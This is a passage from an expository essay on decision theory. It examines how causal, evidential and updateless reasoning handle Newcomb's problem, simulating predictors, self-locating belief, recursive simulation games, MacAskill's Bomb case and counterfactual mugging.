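Deliberation can lead to either box. If *q* is the agent's credence that she will take A, then under CDT A is worth 100*q* and B is worth 10(1 − *q*), which are equal when *q* is 1/11. Leaning towards a box makes it look better, so deliberation moves away from this tie, whereas in Damascus leaning towards a city made it look worse and pushed the traveller back towards the tie. An agent who has taken B all her life might start with *q* at 0.05. She would value A at 5 and B at 9.5, lean further towards B, and end up certain that she will take it.

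The tickle defence can't help her by making her act uninformative about the prediction. Skyrms proves this using a problem of the same form with prizes of 1 and 2. The agent starts out certain that the predictor is right. If deliberation weakened that certainty, she would be open to a Dutch book, because a bettor could buy a bet on a wrong prediction from her for nothing and later sell it back to her at a profit. Her act therefore stays perfectly correlated with the prediction. Under EDT, A is still worth 100 and B 10 however close she comes to deciding on B, while under CDT the value of A falls towards 0. Skyrms concedes that a defender of the tickle defence might deny that a suitably rational agent could begin with such credences.

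Arntzenius deals with multiple stable outcomes by requiring that an ideally rational person always be in a state of equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium available to her have a higher value. She therefore takes box A. This is clearly the better result, but CDT doesn't explain it. For an agent who is already sure of B, box A has a causal value of 0, and on Armendt's version of CDT she should take B. To prefer A, she has to compare the 100 that one copy gets with the 10 that the other gets. Skyrms shows that these values, U(A | A) and U(B | B), are the ones EDT assigns. Arntzenius's requirement thus reintroduces EDT's comparison, but only between choices that are already equilibria by CDT's standard. It doesn't bring back one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box isn't such an equilibrium.

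The agent can learn from the copy's agreement that deciding on the act would not itself give her a reason to change her mind, which is useful if she has to carry out the plan later. But she can't learn from it which of two acts is better when each act's copy agrees with it, and a copy's disagreement with one act is no reason to prefer another whose copy would also disagree. With the two boxes, each copy judges its own act best, as in the five-step argument, and each is right about its own situation. An agent who wants the 100 has to compare what the copies receive.

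## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a simulation of you

The traveller's copy in Damascus exists only in her reasoning, so it knows only what it decided, but a copy simulated by a predictor can do some thinking of its own. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor scans the agent and runs a simulation of her choosing between the two boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if the simulation takes only the opaque box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

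David Lewis thought simulating the agent was the ideal way to predict her choice. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds it strange that Lewis and others described such replicas without noticing that the person deliberating might be the replica. If the simulation is good enough, it has the agent's memories, sees the same two boxes and weighs the same arguments. It shares all her beliefs, including any belief about the best act, but some of those beliefs are true only of her.

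| Belief | Real agent | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is reliable | True | True |
| I am choosing for real money | True | False |
| The predictor has already filled the real box or left it empty | True | False |
| If I take both boxes, the real agent gets $1,000 more than if I take one | True | False |

The last belief, about the best act, is false of the simulation because a simulation that takes both boxes costs the real agent a million dollars. But "taking one box is the better bet, given what I know" must be true of both or false of both, since they know the same things. The agent should act on this belief because she can't tell which of the two she is. As with twins that run the same function, their agreement is no extra evidence for it. If someone told her that the simulation had taken one box, she would learn what is in the real box, but not that taking one box is wise.

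### Why a follower of CDT would take one box

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe how this uncertainty can lead CDT to recommend taking one box. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made similar arguments in the mid-2000s. Neal's new paper sets out what the real agent receives in each case:

| | I am real, and my copy took one box | I am real, and my copy took both | I am the copy, and the real agent takes one box | I am the copy, and the real agent takes both |
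|---|---|---|---|---|
| I take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| I take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000 whatever her copy did. If she is the copy, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000 whatever the real agent does. With a credence of one half in each, taking one box is better by

(1/2 × $1,000,000) − (1/2 × $1,000) = $499,500.

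She doesn't need to be this unsure. With these prizes, taking one box is better if her credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

This calculation counts only what the copy's choice would cause. It doesn't assume that the copy is a good judge of the best action, so an agent could accept the calculation and still reject the five-step argument. It also differs from FDT, which treats the prediction and the real choice as determined together, whereas here the agent controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

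EDT also recommends taking one box here, but Neal finds that the advantage of doing so differs from that under CDT. If the predictor is right with probability R, taking one box is better by $999,000 × R under EDT, and by $499,500 under CDT whatever R is. When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about twice as large because it also includes the benefit of the other version probably taking one box.

### What the simulation wants

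The argument depends on a simulated copy wanting the real agent to be rich. The copy has little to gain for itself, since the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it decides. If the agent would not care about the real person's winnings if she learned that she was the simulation, she should choose as if she were real. CDT then goes back to recommending both boxes, while EDT still recommends one.

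Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the copy to be indifferent to the real person, because their thoughts are almost identical and the copy is never sure that it isn't the real person. He even doubts that this attitude is coherent. Who someone is changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future.

This last argument is not decisive. A person's future self continues her present life, but the real agent does not continue the simulation's life, so someone could consistently care about her own future and not about a duplicate's. The argument for one box works only for agents who, if simulated, would care what the real agent gets, though a designer could give a program that concern. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, assume that simulated agents care only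 about what happens in the real world, and point out that a program's designer would naturally want this. They contrast their agents with Dr. Evil, a villain in an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone simulates Dr. Evil and threatens to torture the simulation unless it cooperates. The threat works only on an agent who cares what happens to it if it is the simulation.

Neal also assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. If it wouldn't be, he thinks the agent can infer from her own consciousness that she is real, and should take both boxes. But an unconscious simulation would go through the same steps. It would falsely conclude that it was conscious and therefore real, and would take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. A follower of CDT can accept this and still take both boxes, since the real agent can no longer change what is in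 the opaque box, but she should expect to find it empty.

### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

Neal thinks only a simulation could make a predictor almost perfect. Someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and a predictor can't work out such things from general facts about her. A moderately good predictor needs no simulation. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. No copy of the agent exists in this case, and Neal argues that she should take both boxes.

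Cooper and colleagues ask whether the argument for taking one box might apply even when nobody runs a simulation. They consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. Before the prediction, the expected value is $750,000 for a policy of taking one box and $251,000 for a policy of taking both. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box with a probability of one half, and on tails it simulates the agent and predicts that the agent will choose as the simulation did.

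The agent now has to form a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several indistinguishable situations is her own. She could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Philosophers known as "halfers" say that she has learned nothing about the coin, since someone faces the choice either way. They keep her credence in tails at 1/2 and split it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three situations a credence of 1/3.

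Taking one box is better on both views, by about $249,250 for a halfer and $332,667 for a thirder. On average 1.5 versions of the agent face the choice, and 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000, which is the difference in value between the policies of taking one box ($750,000) and taking both ($251,000). In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind. When everything that depends on the agent does so through exact copies of her, CDT combined with the thirder's credences can always endorse the policy that looked best beforehand.

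In Neal's town, though, the coin and the simulation would be fictions. An agent there who gave a credence of 1/3 to being a simulation would be doubting that she is a real person in front of two boxes, which she has good reason to believe. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this might be justified if whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how it behaves. She should then regard a prediction that is bound to match her act as a copy of herself. This is easier to accept for a detailed simulation than for a guess based on bowling scores.

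### Several simulations

If a predictor runs more than one simulation, the copies can share every belief and still act differently. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and goes by the majority. Suppose that each version of the agent, real or simulated, takes one box with probability *p*. Her credence in being real is then 1/4. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Taking one box is therefore better by

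(3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000) − (1/4 × $1,000).

This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983, which also gives the real agent the highest expected winnings, eight cents more than the million she would get by always taking one box. Neal uses this tiny gain to reject the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always make the same choice. They agree on the best probability but may then take different numbers of boxes.

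However, if the agent is sure that every version of her takes both boxes, *p* is zero and the formula favors taking both by $250, because one simulation choosing differently can't change the majority. She would then keep taking both boxes and collect $1,000. As with the two closed boxes in the last section, expecting to make a bad choice can give her a reason to make it.

Cooper and colleagues find the same thing in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only she defects she gets 5, and if only she cooperates she gets 0. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

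1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea could be any of six simulations or herself, so the thirder's credence that she is herself is 1/7. CDT then endorses three different policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff |
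|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is her best available policy, but cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst. Her uncertainty about who she is makes the best policy acceptable under CDT, but doesn't ensure that she will find it.

Some kinds of dependence can't be modelled by any fixed number of simulated choices. In another version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random one time in five, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). Sampling Dorothea's choices a fixed number of times gives a polynomial in *p*, which can't equal this square root. One can approximate the square root with more and more simulations, or find a simulation model that is accurate only for small changes to Dorothea's policy.

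*Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT) does without the simulations. It asks how strongly each part of the world would respond to a small change in the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being that part is proportional to the strength of the response, multiplied by the number of times she expects that part to act. She also needs an estimate of how her choice would affect what it does. In the square-root case, Dorothea can have a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 3 × 0.2. So cooperating is better by

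(5/6 × 3 × 0.2) − (1/6 × 2) = 1/6,

and always cooperating is indeed the best policy.

But Dorothea has no evidence that she has a 5/6 chance of being Theodora. Cooper and colleagues note that any one problem has infinitely many sets of GGT credences, all of which make CDT endorse the same policies. The credences work more like weights in a calculation than like estimates of who she is. The agent may even have to give some credence to being someone whose observations differ from her own. If twins wear shoes of different colours, for example, an agent who rules out being her twin after looking at her feet may no longer be able to justify cooperating.

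GGT also requires the effects of the agent's policy to vary smoothly as the policy changes. This excludes a predictor that treats an agent who never randomises differently from one who randomises very slightly. Cooper and colleagues also assume that whatever depends on the agent randomises afresh each time it acts. If a policy's effects can jump suddenly, they can construct a problem in which CDT rejects the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. An agent with reasonable beliefs, in their sense, takes seriously the possibility of being an exact copy that might exist, and gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

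### Simulations inside simulations

Kovarik and colleagues study agents that deliberately make each other unsure whether they are real. Suppose Ruth and Tom, from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, are programs, and a device shows them a simulation of their game before they play. If they watch only one simulation, both then know that they are real and that neither's choice can influence the other's, so they defect.

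The device works better if the simulated players also watch a simulation first, as do the players in that simulation, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device runs each further simulation only with probability *s*, such as 0.99. A player knows how many levels she has watched below her, but not how many are above her. Her credence in being real is 1 − *s*, or 1 per cent if *s* is 0.99.

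Suppose that both players cooperate unless they have watched someone defect. Ruth gets 3 in the real game if she cooperates. If she defects, she gets 4 if she is real, but if she is a simulation the players above her see it and defect, and the real Ruth gets 1. Defecting is worth

(1 − *s*) × 4 + *s* × 1 = 4 − 3*s*,

so cooperating is at least as good when *s* is 1/3 or more. When Ruth was a person whom Tom might see through, the same formula applied, with the probability of detection in place of *s*. In both cases she cooperates because someone may observe her defecting and respond. She doesn't need to think that her choice is evidence about Tom's, so the argument does not depend on how one resolves Newcomb's problem.

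Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly for an uncertain number of rounds, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore shares the drawbacks of repeated games: mutual defection is still stable, and one player can extort the other, for instance by insisting on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulation levels below is divisible by ten.

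The dispute between halfers and thirders doesn't arise here, because at most one version of Ruth chooses after watching exactly seven levels. She therefore doesn't have to divide her credence between several versions of herself in the same run. Her observations are also accurate, since the copies below her did what she watched them do.

The arrangement requires simulations that the players can't tell from reality. These are easy to build if the players are simple programs that receive only a list of earlier results and return a number, such as how much to donate to a charity. It would be much harder if the players had access to their owners' online bank accounts, because the simulation would need a convincing replica of the bank.

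### Copies that see things that aren't there

A predictor may need to know what an agent would do in a situation that never arises, and then it has to show the simulation something false. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent seeing the million-dollar box full, and fills the real one only if the simulation takes that box alone. The simulation falsely believes that there is a million dollars in front of it.

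If the agent is sure she is real, EDT and CDT both imply that she should take both boxes when she sees the million. The money is already there, and taking both gets her $1,000 more. But a reliable predictor would foresee this, so someone who reasons this way will almost never see a full box in reality.

Doubt about whether she is real changes CDT's advice. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that she is sure she will take both boxes if she sees a million dollars. Then the real box is empty, and the only version of her who ever sees a full one is the simulation. On seeing the million she should conclude that she is the simulation, much as the exploring copy in the five-and-ten problem could conclude that it was hypothetical. But if she is the simulation, she should take one box, so taking both is not ratifiable. If she expects to take only the full box, both versions of her see the million,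 and she has a credence of one half in being either. When the real box is empty, she would settle for the $1,000. So taking one box is better by

(1/2 × $999,000) − (1/2 × $1,000) = $499,000,

and it is ratifiable.

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a harsher case, called Bomb, as an objection to FDT. You must take one of two boxes, Right, which costs $100, or Left, which is free but contains a bomb that you can see and that will burn you to death if you take the box. A long-dead predictor simulated you in this situation and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision procedure outputs "Left" there is almost certainly no bomb.

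This is less absurd than it seems to someone looking at a bomb, because the simulation also sees one, and its bomb can't hurt anybody. If you are sure that you take Left when you see a bomb, a real bomb appears only when the predictor errs, so you can be almost certain that you are the simulation and that taking Left is safe. But if you are sure that you take Right, both the simulation and the real you see a bomb. Your credence in being real is then one half, and nobody should accept an even chance of burning to death for an even chance of saving $100. CDT therefore recommends whichever choice you are already sure you will make, and self-locating doubt doesn't determine which that should be.

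It also doesn't support taking Left if you know that you are real, which is how MacAskill's readers naturally understand the case. Anyone defending Left must then argue that the choice should not depend on that knowledge.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, who proposed the chicken rule, also devised the best-known problem of this kind, *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. He tells you all this, shows you that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

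Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

(1/2 × $10,000) − (1/2 × $100) = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying seems to cost $100 and bring nothing in return.

Suppose the predictor predicts your choice by simulating you, and runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads. He has to show the simulation a coin that has landed tails. The real you therefore sees tails if the real coin lands tails, and only the simulation sees tails if it lands heads. So seeing tails is no evidence about how the real coin landed, and your credence that you are the simulation is one half. If you care about the real you, CDT recommends paying, by the same margin of $4,950.

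Unlike "I am choosing for real money", "the coin landed tails" is a belief about the world rather than about yourself. It is still true if you are real and false if you are the simulation, so you can be wrong about the world because of where you are in it. If the predictor instead relies on your church membership, there is no simulation, so what you see is accurate and CDT recommends keeping the $100.

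### When the copy's arithmetic is wrong

The predictor can replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is odd. If it is odd, he asks for $100. If it is even, he pays $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid if it had been odd. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit may give each possibility a credence of one half, so, as with the coin, a policy of paying seems to have an expected value of $4,950. The agent then calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, and hears the predictor ask for the money.

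If the digit is really even, a simulation of the agent in this position has to reach a false result. The predictor might tamper with the simulated copy's calculator or its memory of the steps. The copy is then wrong about something that could not have been otherwise, whereas a coin that landed heads might have landed tails. Checking the calculation doesn't help, because the predictor can tamper with the check too.

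Nesov defends the chicken rule on the ground that an agent doesn't know whether its situation is real or an impossible supposition, and this defence applies to such a copy too. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, he adds that even knowledge reached by pure calculation may be incorrect in an impossible situation. He thinks that what the agent does there still matters, because someone in a real situation may be predicting it and may act on the prediction. Agents therefore have reason to learn to reason well both about and within situations that may be impossible.

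Nesov points out that an agent examining its own code needs a response ready for every result it might get, although only one of those results is real. He did not mention pi in this exchange, but an agent facing the mugger is in a similar position. It needs a response to "the digit is odd" and another to "the digit is even", and the mugger rewards it for having the right response to a result that may be false.

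Shmi replied that an agent with a false result needs a better analysis, and added that the same error could arise in analysing somebody else's algorithm, so the difficulty seemed to have little to do with decision theory. A better analysis would help an agent with a faulty calculator, but not one facing the mugger, because he would simulate the better analysis too and make it return the same false result.

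Nesov's position goes further than doubt about being a simulation, because it applies even if nobody runs one. The predictor might only reason about what the agent would do if it found the digit to be odd, in which case the copy is imaginary. In the professor's case, the agent asked how far to trust its imagined copy. If Nesov is right, the agent may itself be the imagined copy, so it also has to ask how far to trust its own beliefs. The answer rarely affects what it should do, because few people's plans depend on what an agent would do if pi were different.

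### Choosing a policy or acting on what one sees

An agent that makes *updateless choices* picks the policy that was best before any observation. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed it to do. Such an agent takes one box when both are transparent and pays the mugger whether the predictor used a coin or pi. It also takes Left in Bomb if it considers burning to death less than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing $1.

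The main argument for being updateless is that agents who pay the mugger average $4,950 per toss, while agents who refuse average nothing. An updateless agent also doesn't have to settle whether it is a simulation, whether simulations are conscious or how to divide its credence among them. It can also choose between acts when more than one is ratifiable. In Bomb, for example, Left and Right are both ratifiable for an agent that may be a simulation, but Left was the better policy beforehand. Where the dependence is smooth, Cooper and colleagues' result guarantees that this kind of policy is among those that CDT can endorse with GGT credences.

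The objection is that an agent should act on what it sees. Someone who knows that the coin landed tails, and that she is real, also knows that nobody will receive $10,000. The average of $4,950 includes the winnings of people whose coins landed heads, and she is not one of them. In Bomb, she would burn to death to follow a policy that saves $100 in other cases.

Her critics can accept that she should have bound herself to the policy beforehand if she could, but they deny that this gives someone who never did so a reason to follow it now. If an eccentric gave a fortune to anyone who believed that the moon was made of cheese, it would be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false. An updateless agent can answer that the mugger rewards a way of acting, not a false belief. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the act is rational for someone who already knows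 that the coin landed tails.

Which policy was best beforehand may also depend on how early the policy is evaluated. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that fills Newcomb's box on the basis of the agent's genes. Once the agent is born, committing to one box can't change the prediction, so from then on the best policy under CDT is still to take both. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by conditioning on the policy, as EDT would, which makes taking one box the best policy whenever it is evaluated. An agent that chooses policies rather than acts therefore still has to decide whether to evaluate them by conditioning or by intervention.

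With pi, it is also unclear what "before any observation" means. The agent's credence in an odd digit was one half only because it had not calculated the digit. It could have done so before the mugger arrived, and then a policy of paying would have seemed to lose it $100. But if an updateless agent ignored every calculation it had ever made, it couldn't work out what any policy was worth. To pay the mugger, it has to rely on the calculation that paying is worth $4,950 on average, while treating the calculation that the digit is odd as only one of two results it might have got.
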